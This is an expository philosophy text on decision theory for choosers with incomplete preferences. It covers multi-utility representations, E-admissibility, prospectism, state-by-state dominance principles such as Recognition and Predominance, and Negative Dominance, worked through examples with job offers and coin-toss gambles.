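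The directions that lead from a gamble to one at least as good form a convex cone. Any positive multiple of such a direction is also in the set. So is the sum of any two, because by transitivity two such moves in a row lead to a gamble at least as good as the first. Because the ranking is closed, the cone includes its boundary.

A cone of this kind is what remains after repeatedly cutting space with flat surfaces through the origin and keeping one side each time. Each cut corresponds to a utility function u, which assigns a number u(z) to each outcome z. The side kept contains the directions that do not lower expected utility, meaning that the changes in probability, each multiplied by the utility of its outcome, add up to zero or more. A move is therefore acceptable exactly when it does not lower expected utility under any of these functions. When preferences are complete and the chooser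 is not indifferent among all gambles, a single cut is enough.

Two utility functions represent the preferences of Aumann's cocoa drinker. Both give tea a utility of 1 and coffee 0, but one gives cocoa 0.25 and the other gives it 0.75. Consider a gamble with a 60% chance of tea and a 40% chance of coffee, and another with a 50% chance of cocoa, 20% of tea and 30% of coffee. The first gamble is the second with its cocoa replaced by an 80% chance of tea and a 20% chance of coffee. She prefers even a 75% chance of tea, with coffee otherwise, to cocoa, so she must prefer the first gamble. Both functions rank it higher too, giving it 0.6 and the second gamble at most 0.575.

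### How far preferences determine the set

In the standard theory, preferences determine the utility function except for its zero point and unit. When a set of utility functions represents the preferences, the zero point and unit of each function can change separately, and the set can also change in other ways without changing the preferences it represents. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, restates the result that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when their enlarged sets are the same. The enlarged set contains every rescaled version of each original function, every weighted average of these, and every function that such averages approach.

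Adding a function for every rate of exchange between u1 and u2 therefore changes none of the preferences of the woman choosing between jobs, and neither does multiplying every score on u1 by a hundred. So it is impossible to tell from her preferences how many functions she "really" has, or whether one of them deserves more weight.

The theorem does not always hold when there are infinitely many outcomes. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok asked whether it holds for gambles with finitely many possible results, drawn from an arbitrary set of outcomes. Leonetti proved that it does if the outcomes can be listed one after another, even in an endless list, and that it can fail otherwise. McCarthy and colleagues showed that when the space of options has uncountably many dimensions, some rankings satisfy independence and mixture continuity but cannot be represented by a set of utility functions. They restored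 the result by adding an axiom called countable domination. This axiom requires a countable list of ranked pairs such that the difference in value between any other ranked pair is at most a finite multiple of some difference on the list.

### Other forms of continuity

These preferences satisfy closedness, so if they have gaps and the chooser has any strict preferences, they violate the strong Archimedean axiom. For many sets of utility functions, they also violate the ordinary Archimedean axiom. In an example from Seidenfeld and colleagues, the worst reward has utility 0, the best has utility 1, and a middle reward may have any utility strictly between them. The chooser prefers one gamble to another only if its expected utility is higher on every function. She prefers the best reward to the middle one and the middle one to the worst, but she can't rank the middle reward against any gamble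 between the best and the worst, however small the chance of the worst.

The Archimedean axiom would require her to prefer the gamble when such a chance is small enough. Yet her utilities are ordinary numbers, so no outcome is infinitely bad. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore replaced the axiom with one about limits. Suppose one sequence of gambles approaches H, another approaches M, and each gamble in the first is worse than its counterpart in the second. If N is better than M, then N must also be better than H.

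Their example uses a stricter unanimity rule, which requires the preferred gamble to score higher on every function. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok require only that it score at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. The two rules can differ when there are ties. For example, the woman's present job ties on u1 with an even chance of jobs B and C, and she prefers that gamble under the weaker rule but not under the stricter one.

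Evren characterized preferences that follow the stricter version. He assumed that small enough changes never destroy a strict preference, and obtained a compact set of functions, each with both of Aumann's properties. He interprets these functions as different selves of one person, because she might act on any of them without going against her own preferences. The set of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok is more like a coalition, since a member who is indifferent between two gambles may have to defer to the others. Evren's version makes choices easier to calculate, but it can leave the woman without a preference for a gamble that is equally good at one rate of exchange and better at all others. He considers this acceptable in a tool of analysis, but a disadvantage in a theory of how people should choose.

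Without any continuity axiom, a set of ordinary utility functions may not be enough to represent a person's preferences. For example, someone might always take the job with more free time and compare pay only to break ties. A function for free time alone would ignore pay. Adding a second function for pay would leave a job with more free time and less pay unranked against the alternative, even though she prefers it. Each member of the set must then be an ordered list of functions, with later ones used only when the earlier ones tie.

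Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, work with the cone itself instead of utility functions. They show that if there is a worst outcome, the cone is equivalent to a structure that statisticians use to represent uncertainty without exact probabilities. The cone can represent preferences like those of the person who puts free time first, which no set of ordinary utility functions can. Leonetti weakened the theory further and showed that reflexivity and independence alone, without transitivity or continuity, lead to a collection of sets of utility functions. One gamble is at least as good as another when each set contains at least one function on which the first gamble does at least as well.

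### A coin toss between two jobs

Suppose the woman can let a fair coin decide between A and B. On u1 the toss has an expected score of 4, the average of 10 and −2, and on u2 it also has an expected score of 4. Her present job scores 0 on both. By the unanimity rule she prefers the toss to her present job, although she prefers neither A nor B to it. The coin does not have to be fair:

| Chance of A (otherwise B) | Expected u1 | Expected u2 | Compared with her present job |
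|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 10 | Incomparable |
| 1/12 | −1 | 9 | Incomparable |
| 1/6 | 0 | 8 | Depends on how she treats ties |
| 1/2 | 4 | 4 | Better |
| 5/6 | 8 | 0 | Depends on how she treats ties |
| 1 | 10 | −2 | Incomparable |

The case for accepting this result is that she is unsure only about the rate of exchange between pay and free time, and the toss is better than her present job at every rate. She knows the probabilities and what each job offers. Suppose a unit of pay is worth r units of free time. Then A is worth 4r − 2 more than her present job, B is worth 4 − 2r more, and the toss is worth the average, r + 1, which is always positive. If r is 3, she gains 10 with A and loses 2 with B. If r is 1/3, she loses two thirds of a unit with A and gains more than three with B. She cannot say which job would be the mistake, but at either end of her range the possible gain is five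 times the possible loss. It would be strange to refuse the toss just because she has not settled on a rate.

Lederman, who rejects the conclusion, puts the case for it in terms of averages. His example has the same numbers, with apples and oranges in place of pay and free time. The gamble brings an average gain of one apple and one orange, and the consumer certainly prefers one more of each to what he has. This assumes that he is roughly neutral towards risk and that an extra apple is worth about as much to him whether he has few or many. If losing two apples would leave him with none, he might value them too highly to want the gamble. It doesn't matter how wide his range of exchange rates is, because a gain in both fruits is an improvement at every exchange rate.

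The argument is stronger when the gamble is repeated. If the consumer accepts a hundred such gambles with independent tosses, he ends up with more of both fruits as long as between 34 and 66 of the tosses come up apples. The chance of that is about 99.9%, so he will almost certainly get something he plainly prefers. This supports a policy of accepting such gambles more directly than it supports accepting a single one.

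Lederman objects that the consumer will take home only one of the two results, and he prefers neither to what he has. On the unanimity view, the gamble can still be better, because on each utility function the advantage of one result can make up for the disadvantage of the other. The same calculation makes an even chance of A+ or B+ better than an even chance of A or B, even if A+ comes on the toss that would otherwise have brought B. Philosophers who compare gambles state by state reject this verdict.

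### Maximal and E-admissible options

The unanimity rule ranks gambles, but the woman still has to choose when it leaves several options unranked. With A, B and her present job on the menu, all three are maximal, though no rate of exchange makes staying the best option. The table gives their scores when u1 and u2 receive different weights that add up to 1:

| Weight on u1 | A | B | Stay | Highest |
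|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −2 | 0 | A |
| 3/4 | 7 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 1/2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | A and B |
| 1/4 | 1 | 7 | 0 | B |
| 0 | −2 | 10 | 0 | B |

An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one admissible utility function. A and B are E-admissible, but staying is not.

The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced this standard in 1974. *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (Levi 2006) illustrates it with two leaders, George and Tony, who must act together in the Iraq War. George ranks staying the course first, a phased withdrawal second, and cutting and running last, while Tony ranks them in reverse. They disagree because they assign different probabilities to the consequences, but the structure is the same as in the choice between jobs.

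Levi sets each man's best option at 1 and his worst at 0. If the phased withdrawal scores less than 0.5 for both, it is closer to the worst than to the best, and Levi calls it "second worst". No weighted average of their views then puts it first, so Levi prohibits it. If it scores 0.5 or more for both, it is a second best, and Levi permits it. On this scale the woman's present job scores 1/6 on both functions, so staying is second worst. An offer D with two more units of both pay and free time would score 5/6 and be a second best.

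Offer D also shows why the averages matter. A beats D by 10 to 8 on u1, and B beats D by 10 to 8 on u2, so D is not E-admissible if only u1 and u2 are admissible. But on the equal-weight average of u1 and u2, D scores 8 while A and B each score 4. Her preferences between gambles can't determine whether to include the averages, since the set represents the same preferences with or without them. Levi would include them. He argues that before George and Tony try to resolve their disagreement, they should treat as permissible every view that preserves all the comparisons they share, including comparisons between gambles.

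Levi attributes the more permissive rule, which allows any maximal option, to Sen and to the statistician Peter Walley. Levi thinks it comes close to abandoning standards of choice, though he concedes that people who disagree about such standards may have no neutral way to settle their disagreement. Sen's rule has the advantage of using only comparisons the chooser actually makes. She prefers neither A nor B to staying, and it is fair to ask why a ranking she does not hold should forbid her to stay. Staying also can't leave her worse off than she is, but this defence works only because the middle job is the one she already has. Sen's rule would still allow the middle job if all three were new to her.

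The best argument for Levi's rule uses coin tosses. Evren describes Klaus, an academic who must book a restaurant for a visiting speaker without knowing her tastes. One restaurant specializes in vegetarian dishes, another in meat, and a third offers both at lower quality. The vegetarian restaurant scores 1 on one utility function and 0 on the other, the meat restaurant has the opposite scores, and the third scores less than 0.5 on both. Klaus can't rank any two of them, but he prefers tossing a coin between the specialists to booking the third, because the toss has an expected score of 0.5 on both functions. Since he can always toss a coin, he has a reason to avoid the third restaurant even though he prefers neither specialist to it.

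Evren proved that, for the kind of preferences he studied, an option is E-admissible under Levi's rule exactly when it remains maximal after every random choice among the options on the menu is added to the menu, provided the set of functions includes the weighted averages of its members. If an option scores highest on some function, no mixture of options beats it on that function, so none beats it on all of them. Conversely, suppose no mixture beats the option on every function. The differences between each mixture's scores and the option's scores form a convex set that does not touch the region where every difference is positive, so a flat surface separates the two. The slope of that surface gives each function a weight, and nothing beats the option on the average with those weights.

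The two rules can give slightly different results when the chooser counts a tie on one utility function and an advantage on another as a preference. On a menu of just her present job and the even chance of B and C, the two options tie for first place on u1, so both are E-admissible. But on this version of the unanimity rule she prefers the gamble, so only the gamble is maximal. Someone who follows this version should therefore require an option to be both maximal and E-admissible.

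Klaus can book either specialist restaurant without tossing the coin, because both bookings are E-admissible. The toss only shows what is wrong with the third restaurant. Only people who already accept that a gamble can be better than an option when none of its outcomes is better than that option will find this argument persuasive. Someone who denies that the toss between A and B is better than her present job does not have this reason to give the job up.

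Levi's rule also means that pairwise comparisons do not settle every choice. Staying would be E-admissible if the woman's only alternative were A, or if it were B, but it is not when both offers are available, even though she prefers neither to staying. *Parity, prospects, and predominance* (Doody 2019) gives a similar example with desserts. An apple pie is delicious but unhealthy, a bowl of blueberries is healthy but less tasty, and a cantaloupe cake is slightly tastier than the berries and slightly healthier than the pie. A chooser might be unable to rank any two of the three and still have no way of weighing taste against health that puts the cake first. Her ranking of the desserts does not show this, but her preferences between gambles can, because she will prefer some random choice between the pie and the berries to the cake.

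### Prospectism and the vote among rankings

The philosopher Caspar Hare proposed a similar rule, called prospectism, in 2010. It uses coherent completions, which are utility functions that fill the gaps in a person's preferences without reversing any of them. She may choose an option if, on at least one such function, no alternative has higher expected utility. The permitted options are therefore the E-admissible ones when every coherent completion counts as admissible. Doody groups prospectism with the views of Levi, Sen, I. J. Good and Paul Weirich. These views permit the same options in many gambles, including the one between sweetened prizes, but Sen's rule is more permissive in the choice between A, B and staying.

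If the options are A+, A and B, prospectism permits A+ and B but rules out A, because A+ has higher utility on every completion. The philosopher Martin Peterson objected that someone might therefore swap A+ for B and later B for A, and end up with a worse job than the one she started with.

In *Ensemble Prospectism*, Kaivanto (2016) responds by using all the completions together. Three rankings without ties keep A+ above A: A+ > B > A, B > A+ > A, and A+ > A > B. Kaivanto treats each ranking as a voter. A+ comes first in two of them and B in one, and A+ never comes last. The refined rule therefore selects A+, so the chooser keeps it and never starts Peterson's series of swaps. Kaivanto also argues that A+ will more likely than not turn out to have the higher utility.

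Adding options that she would certainly reject can change the result from favouring A+ to favouring B. Suppose we add B−, a slightly worse version of B. There are now six possible rankings, and A+ and B each come first in three. If we also add a still worse version of B, there are ten rankings, and B comes first in six.

The claim about better than even odds has a similar weakness. The argument assumes that if B is better than A, then A+ and B are equally likely to be the better of the two. Nothing in the chooser's preferences supports that assumption. Counting utility functions instead of rankings does not justify it either, because the result depends on how the range of utility functions is described. In the job example, A+ is better than B when a unit of pay is worth more than 0.92 units of free time. If every value of pay in free time from 1/3 to 3 counts equally, A+ is better in 78%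 of the range. But one can describe the same range by the value of free time in pay, which also runs from 1/3 to 3. If all those values count equally, A+ is better in only 28% of the range.

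## The view that gambles should be compared state by state

Under the unanimity rule, a gamble's ranking depends only on its outcomes and their chances, not on which outcome comes on heads and which on tails. Some philosophers think this pairing can matter to a chooser with preference gaps, because taking one gamble instead of another means getting one particular outcome instead of another. They hold that she need not prefer a gamble if she knows she won't prefer the outcome it gives her to the one the other gamble would have given her.

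### The opaque sweetening case

*Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) raised the problem that divides the two sides, using an example that Bales, Cohen and Handfield quote in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. A coin toss decides which of two items, A and B, goes into which of two opaque boxes, and the chooser then sees a dollar go into the right-hand box. She has no preference between A and B, and adding a dollar to either would not give her a preference. The problem is whether she may take the left-hand box.

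The job offers can be arranged in the same way. Suppose the woman must choose between two gambles on a fair coin:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B |
| Sweetened | B+ | A+ |

The sweetened gamble offers better jobs with the same chances, so the unanimity rule and prospectism both favour it. But she gets B+ instead of A if the coin lands heads and A+ instead of B if it lands tails, and she doesn't prefer the replacement in either case.

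Hare says the problem leaves decision theorists with two options, and he worked out a way to extend the standard theory for each.

### The case for being free to choose the plain gamble

Suppose the woman could find out how the coin landed before choosing. She would then be comparing either A with B+ or B with A+, and she already knows that she would have no preference in either case. Hare suggested that it must be at least permissible to defer to a better-informed version of oneself. If so, it is permissible for her to have no preference now.

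Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, who reject this argument, divide it into two steps:

1. If a gamble's outcome is in no state preferred to the other gamble's, the chooser can be certain that she would not prefer that gamble if she were fully informed.
2. If she can be certain of that, she need not prefer the gamble now.

The first step is safe as long as the information doesn't change how she ranks the outcomes themselves. The dispute is about the second step. Bales and colleagues compare it to Reflection, the principle that people should already hold the opinions they expect to hold later. The known counterexamples to Reflection involve a future self who is irrational or who has information that nobody else could get, and Bales and colleagues see neither problem here.

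Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, defends the same conclusion by appealing to the purpose of decision theory. She argues that people want good outcomes, and calculate expected value only because they often don't know which option will lead to the best one. If they already know that neither option will turn out better than the other, a theory that still requires them to choose a particular one requires something they have no interest in. Schoenfield compares such a theory to a doctor who recommends spinach over kale when neither is healthier, and says it has an "expected-value fetish". She writes about value, but adds that the argument can be restated in terms of preferences.

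In Schoenfield's main example, a donor with a large sum in cash can either pay for fifty extra free meals a day for homeless people or start an arts programme at a school in a poor area, and the two outcomes are on a par. The office for one donation is to the east and the office for the other is to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which and has no way to find out. He sees a man walking east with a heavy suitcase and can give him a lift if he drives that way. The unanimity rule requires him to go east. Schoenfield thinks he may go either way, because he knows that adding a benefit as small as a lift to either donation would not make it better than the other.

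Many readers will feel that he ought to help the man. Schoenfield replies that driving west might show a bad character without being the wrong choice. She also thinks the feeling comes from more ordinary cases. Usually we can't rule out that the two main outcomes are equally good, or that one is better, so an extra benefit is worth taking. Only someone certain that the outcomes are on a par can ignore the benefit.

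Anyone who accepts these arguments must hold that it can matter which outcome goes with which state. If the sweetened gamble gave A+ on heads and B+ on tails, it would be better than the plain gamble in both states, and the woman would have to prefer it. Yet because the coin is fair, swapping the outcomes in this way doesn't change the chance of getting each one. Doody explains in *Hard Choices Made Harder* why defenders of the view can accept this. On their view, a person's attitude to two options should ideally match how the options actually compare. Moving outcomes between states changes what she can know about how they compare, even when the states are equally likely.

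### Recognition, Link and Competitiveness

Philosophers have stated the underlying principle in several ways. According to Hare's version, Recognition, a chooser may take either of two options if, in every state, she has no preference between their outcomes.

Schoenfield's principle, Link, applies when only considerations of value are relevant, and it has two parts. If the chooser is certain that one option will bring about more value than the other, she must take it. If she is certain that neither will bring about more value than the other, she may take either. The second part plays the same role as Recognition.

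Bales and colleagues' principle, Competitiveness, says that an option is permissible if there is no state in which its outcome is worse than an alternative's, however many options there are. They present it as a close relative of dominance, the principle that one should take an option that is at least as good in every state and better in some. Like dominance, it needs a restriction, so they apply it only where the choice doesn't affect the probabilities of the states. Without that restriction, someone who hears an air-raid siren might reason that she will either die or survive, and that either way she would rather not spend the time in a shelter. She would be ignoring the fact that sheltering makes survival more likely.

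Statewise maximality is the corresponding principle for preferences rather than choices. It implies that the woman need not prefer the sweetened gamble, because there is no state in which she prefers its outcome to the plain gamble's.

### Predominance

Hare also had an argument for the other side. The dollar is a reason to take the right-hand box, and the chooser has no reason to take the left-hand one instead, because anything she might find in it could just as well be in the other. He argued that it is irrational to do something one has no reason to do when one has a reason to do something else.

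Schoenfield replies that this depends on how we count reasons. If the donor's reason for driving west is that he could help whichever programme is there, it is not also a reason to drive east.

Bales and colleagues object to counting the parts of an outcome separately, and give the example of a man who has lost his clothes in a fire. He takes one of two boxes, and his choice and a coin toss determine whether he gets a voucher for a suit shop or one for a casual shop. The right-hand box also contains a dollar. If the coin lands heads, both boxes also contain a suit. He would much rather have the casual voucher and a suit than anything that includes the suit-shop voucher.

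| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Suit voucher, suit, $1 | Casual voucher, $1 |
| Left | Casual voucher, suit | Suit voucher |

Each box gives him the same chance of each voucher and of the suit, and only the right-hand box gives him a dollar. Each of his reasons, taken alone, favours the right-hand box or neither box. But only the left-hand box can give him the combination he really wants. The example is a good objection to Hare's argument, but not to prospectism, which also allows him to take the left-hand box.

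In *Parity, prospects, and predominance*, Doody takes Hare's argument more seriously. Someone who took the box without the dollar would have no satisfactory answer if asked why. He therefore looks for a case in which the chooser does have an answer. A coin toss decides which of two boxes contains a ski holiday and which contains a beach holiday, and the larger box also contains a dollar. The chooser can pay 15 cents for the larger box or roll a die. If the die shows 1, she gets the smaller box, and otherwise she gets the larger box for free.

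| Coin and die | Pay | Roll | Which she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, 1 | Ski and $0.85 | Beach | Neither |
| Heads, 2–6 | Ski and $0.85 | Ski and $1 | Roll |
| Tails, 1 | Beach and $0.85 | Ski | Neither |
| Tails, 2–6 | Beach and $0.85 | Beach and $1 | Roll |

Both options give her an even chance of each holiday. Paying adds a certain 85 cents, while rolling adds a five-sixths chance of a dollar, worth about 83 cents on average. If she values small sums in proportion to their size and independently of the holidays, the unanimity rule requires her to pay. But Doody's principle of Predominance permits an option if, compared with each alternative, it is worse in no state and better in at least one. Rolling is never worse than paying and has a five-sixths chance of being better, so Predominance allows her to roll.

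This time she can explain her choice, because rolling will probably give her something she prefers and paying certainly won't. According to Doody, a rule based only on outcomes and their chances can never give that reason any weight, and he doubts that a consideration that could never affect a choice is a reason. He also states a more cautious principle in *Hard Choices Made Harder*. If one option is never worse than another and has a better than even chance of being better, the chooser need not prefer the other.

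The principles apply to different cases:

| Principle | Allows the plain gamble? | Allows rolling the die? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Yes | Doesn't apply |
| Link | Yes | Doesn't apply |
| Competitiveness | Yes | Yes |
| Predominance | Doesn't apply | Yes |

With only two options, Recognition and Predominance never apply to the same choice, because Recognition requires that neither option is better in any state, while Predominance requires that one of them is better in at least one state. Together they cover every choice that Competitiveness covers. A person can therefore accept Predominance and still agree with Hare that the woman must take the sweetened gamble.

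It is tempting to go further and require people to take an option that is never worse and sometimes better. Bales and colleagues find this plausible and call a principle of this kind Strong Competitiveness. Doody rejects it because it can make preferences go round in a circle. Francis and Gustafsson give an example with three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
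| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

G1 is better than G2 in the first state, where it gives A+ instead of A, and their outcomes in the other two states are incomparable. Likewise, G2 is better than G3 only in the second state, and G3 is better than G1 only in the third, with incomparable outcomes in the remaining states. A chooser who had to prefer the never-worse gamble in each pair would prefer G1 to G2, G2 to G3, and G3 to G1. Predominance avoids this cycle because it only gives permission.

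### Deferentialism

A principle about options that are never worse in any state does not help when each option is better in some states and worse in others. Hare's deferentialism turns the idea behind Recognition into a complete rule. Like prospectism, it uses the coherent completions of the chooser's preferences, but it allows a different utility function in each state. An option is permissible if, on some assignment of these utility functions to states, no alternative has a higher expected utility.

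The motive for this view is deference to a better-informed self. If the woman learned that the coin had landed heads, she could use any rate of exchange in her range to choose between A and B+. If she learned that it had landed tails, she could use any rate in her range, including a different one, to choose between B and A+.

Adding up scores from different functions makes sense only on a common scale. As Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, explains, Hare's rule uses functions that all give one chosen outcome a utility of 0 and another a utility of 1. The woman's functions meet this condition once we divide them by four, because u1 and u2 both give her present job 0 and a job with one more unit of both pay and free time 4. Without the division, the expected scores are:

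| Function for heads | Function for tails | Plain | Sweetened |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | u1 | 4 | 5 |
| u2 | u2 | 4 | 5 |
| u1 | u2 | 10 | −1 |
| u2 | u1 | −2 | 11 |

In the third row, if the coin lands heads, u1 assigns 10 to A and −1 to B+. If it lands tails, u2 assigns 10 to B and −1 to A+. The plain gamble scores higher, so she may take it. The other rows show that she may also take the sweetened gamble.

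The same method works for any choice between two gambles where the first never gives a worse outcome than the second. In each state, some function scores the first gamble's outcome at least as high as the second's, and if she uses those functions, the first gamble's expected score is at least as high too. She may also use a single function throughout, so deferentialism permits everything that prospectism permits. This is one reason it violates Strong Competitiveness. If the woman can have A+ for certain, the plain gamble's outcome is no better than A+ in states where it gives A, and incomparable with A+ in states where it gives B. But on u2 the plain gamble scores 4 and A+ scores −1, so deferentialism permits her to gamble.

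The freedom extends to gambles where she can rank every outcome. Suppose she can keep her present job or accept an even chance of gaining two units of pay or losing one, with no change in her free time. Each function, used alone, gives the bet a higher expected score than her present job. But u2 assigns 2 to the two extra units, and u1 assigns −3 to the lost unit. If she uses u2 for the win and u1 for the loss, the bet has an expected score of −0.5, so she may refuse it. Lederman shows that if someone sets no limits on her rate of exchange between marbles and matchsticks, deferentialism permits her to turn down an even chance of winning a hundred matchsticks or losing one.

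Hare favored prospectism over deferentialism, but called the choice between them "a difficult, open problem", according to a review of his 2013 book *The Limits of Kindness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

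## The view that a better gamble must contain a better outcome

Someone can refuse to rank the coin toss between jobs A and B above the woman's present job without comparing gambles state by state. Lederman proposed a weaker principle, Negative Dominance, under which a chooser prefers one gamble to another only if she prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second, whichever states they occur in. The woman prefers neither A nor B to her present job, so under this principle she doesn't prefer the toss to it.

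The principle is hardly controversial for someone with complete preferences. If she prefers no outcome of L to any outcome of M, she finds every outcome of M at least as good as every outcome of L, and no plausible theory would rank L higher. This reasoning doesn't apply if her preferences are incomplete, so the principle then needs a separate defence.

### The Hard Game

In Lederman's example, Mira owns five marbles and five matchsticks and loves both, for quite different reasons. In his Hard Game, a coin toss decides whether she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles, or gains four marbles and loses two matchsticks. These results correspond to offers A (4, −2) and B (−2, 4), with matchsticks in place of pay and marbles in place of free time. Mira can't rank either result against what she has now. Over these small numbers, each extra marble or matchstick is worth as much to her as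 the one before, and she neither seeks nor avoids risk.

Since Mira doesn't care about games of chance for their own sake, she can only want to play one because of what she might win. If she prefers none of the prizes to what she already has, nothing seems left to explain a preference for the game. Other people might prefer it because they enjoy coin tosses, are glad not to have to make a hard decision themselves, or like the symmetry of the two prizes. Lederman's full statement of the principle exempts them by covering only people who prefer gambles because of the prizes.

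Lederman also imagines offering Mira all three results as sure things: keep what she has, take the first trade, or take the second. She has no preference among them and may choose any. Then she is offered a choice between keeping what she has and letting a coin toss pick one of the trades. Under the unanimity rule, she must prefer the coin toss. Lederman finds it bizarre that she could be free to choose any of the three results and yet have to prefer a random choice between two of them to the third.

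This argument has no force against someone who follows Levi's rule, which already forbids Mira from keeping what she has when both trades are available. Lederman finds this prohibition implausible too, because the rule lets her keep what she has when only one trade is available.

He thinks the problem is that an average doesn't record which amounts came together. The Hard Game has an average result of (1, 1), and so does what he calls the Easy Game, which gives an even chance of (4, 4) and (−2, −2). In the Easy Game, a gain in one respect comes with a gain in the other, whereas in the Hard Game, Mira gets a large gain in one respect only along with a loss in the other.

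Anyone persuaded by the explanatory argument should want a theory that rules out more than Negative Dominance does. Suppose the woman is offered a gamble that gives her job A with probability 49.9%, job B with probability 49.9%, and job C with probability 0.2%, where C brings half a unit more of both pay and free time than her present job. She prefers C to her present job, so Negative Dominance no longer rules out preferring the gamble. But a 0.2% chance of a slightly better job hardly explains that preference.

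### Why it is weaker than comparing state by state

Philosophers who accept Hare's Recognition must also let the woman refuse the toss between A and B, because she doesn't prefer its outcome to her present job in either state. But they can let her refuse the toss without accepting Recognition. In the choice between the plain gamble (A or B) and the sweetened one (B+ or A+), she prefers A+ to A, though the two occur in different states. Negative Dominance is therefore consistent with her preferring the sweetened gamble, as Lederman thinks she should.

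He gives a further reason for stopping at the weaker principle, which carries over to jobs as follows:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pay changes | (−4, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Only free time changes | (0, −2) | (0, 4) | (0, 1) |

Each gamble varies only one good. If the woman values that good in proportion to its amount and is neutral about risk, the pay gamble is exactly as good to her as her present job, and the free-time gamble is as good as one extra unit of free time, so she should prefer the free-time gamble. Yet if the coin lands heads, the free-time gamble gives her four more units of pay and two fewer of free time than the pay gamble, which is the trade in offer A that she can't evaluate. If it lands tails, she gets four fewer units of pay and four more of free time, and she can't evaluate that either. Recognition therefore lets her take the pay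 gamble. Lederman considers this a powerful argument against Recognition, because the principle conflicts with the ordinary treatment of gambles that involve no hard trade-offs within themselves. Negative Dominance is consistent with that treatment, since she prefers (0, 4), a possible outcome of the free-time gamble, to (−4, 0), a possible outcome of the pay gamble.

### The sixth axiom of Partial Decision Theory

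Bonatti and colleagues had used a similar idea in 2014, in a system called Partial Decision Theory. It has six axioms, none of which is continuity. Five are familiar: reflexivity in place of completeness, transitivity, monotonicity in probability, and the weak and strict parts of one-way independence. The sixth is new: if the chooser prefers pM + (1 − p)M′ to pL + (1 − p)L′, then she prefers at least one of M and M′ to at least one of L and L′.

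Bonatti and colleagues added the sixth axiom because the others don't limit how someone ranks mixtures of things she can't compare. She could be unable to compare L and M and still prefer a mixture with more M in it. They thought the incomparability should persist, at least to some extent, when gambles are mixed.

From these axioms they proved that if every outcome of one gamble is either incomparable with or exactly as good as every outcome of another, the chooser prefers neither gamble. The proof removes one outcome at a time. Suppose she prefers L to M. L can be treated as a mixture of one of its outcomes with the rest of L, and M as a mixture of M with itself. By the sixth axiom, she prefers either that outcome or the rest of L to M. If it is the rest of L, the step is repeated until a single outcome of L is found that she prefers to M. Splitting M in the same way gives an outcome of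 M that is worse than that outcome of L. The sixth axiom therefore implies Negative Dominance for gambles with finitely many outcomes.

Two-way independence rules out the case that motivated the axiom. Two mixtures of A and B differ only in how much probability goes to A instead of B, so if A and B are incomparable, two-way independence makes the mixtures incomparable too. The problem arises only under one-way independence, as with the person who couldn't rank tea against coffee but preferred mixtures with more tea. None of the systems that Sauro, one of the three authors, compared in 2017 includes the sixth axiom.

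Two-way independence doesn't imply the sixth axiom, however, even when combined with solvability and closedness. In a version of Sauro's counterexample, someone can rank gambles on tea, coffee and cocoa only if they give the same chance of cocoa, and then she prefers the one with the higher chance of tea. Four gambles give cocoa chances of 70%, 30%, 62.5% and 37.5%, so she can't rank any two of them. But an even mixture of the first two and an even mixture of the last two both give a 50% chance of cocoa. The first mixture gives a 12.5% chance of tea and the second gives 25%, so she prefers the second. This violates the sixth axiom. It doesn't violate Negative Dominance, because she prefers tea to coffee.

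The difference is that the sixth axiom applies to the gambles inside a mixture and not just to final outcomes. That makes it far too strong for a theory of preference gaps. Suppose the woman prefers A+ to A and can't rank B against either. Consider four gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of A | Chance of A+ | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| K2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| K3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
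| K4 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Moving 1/16 of the probability in K1 from A to A+ improves K1. The result is the same as a 1/4 chance of K2 and a 3/4 chance of B. By the sixth axiom, she must prefer either K2 or B to K1. She can't prefer B to K1, because she doesn't prefer B to either of K1's outcomes, so she prefers K2 to K1.

Now suppose she has a 1/4 chance of K3 and a 3/4 chance of B. Moving a probability of 1/16 from A to A+ turns this mixture into K4, so she must prefer K4 to K3 or to B. She prefers neither of K4's outcomes to B, so she cannot prefer K4 to B and must prefer it to K3.

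By one-way independence, an even mixture of K2 and K4 is then better than an even mixture of K1 and K3. But both mixtures give B a probability of 3/8. The mixture of K1 and K3 gives A+ a probability of 3/8 and A a probability of 1/4, while the mixture of K2 and K4 gives A+ a probability of 1/4 and A a probability of 3/8. The mixture of K1 and K3 must therefore be better, which is a contradiction.

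In Partial Decision Theory, if a chooser can't rank A against B, any improvement to A, however small, must make it better than B. Two options the chooser can't rank therefore pass the usual test for indifference, which is that a slight improvement to either makes it the better one. Bob, the theory's own example, prefers Mary's piano class to her private lessons, so he would have to be able to rank Carl's private lessons against at least one of them even before attending any trial lesson.

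### Vagueness Sure Thing

In *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives*, Manzini and Mariotti (2008) studied another strong principle of this kind, Vagueness Sure Thing. Under this principle, if L is incomparable with M, and L′ with M′, then any mixture of L and L′ is incomparable with the mixture of M and M′ in the same proportion. This requires only one way of pairing the parts so that each pair is incomparable. Negative Dominance requires more, because it rules out a preference for one gamble over another only when no outcome of the first is better than any outcome of the second.

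The woman can't rank A against B+ or B against A+. Vagueness Sure Thing therefore implies that an even chance of A or B is incomparable with an even chance of A+ or B+, although the second gamble stochastically dominates the first. Lederman points out that nobody whose preferences have gaps like hers can accept both this principle and stochastic dominance.

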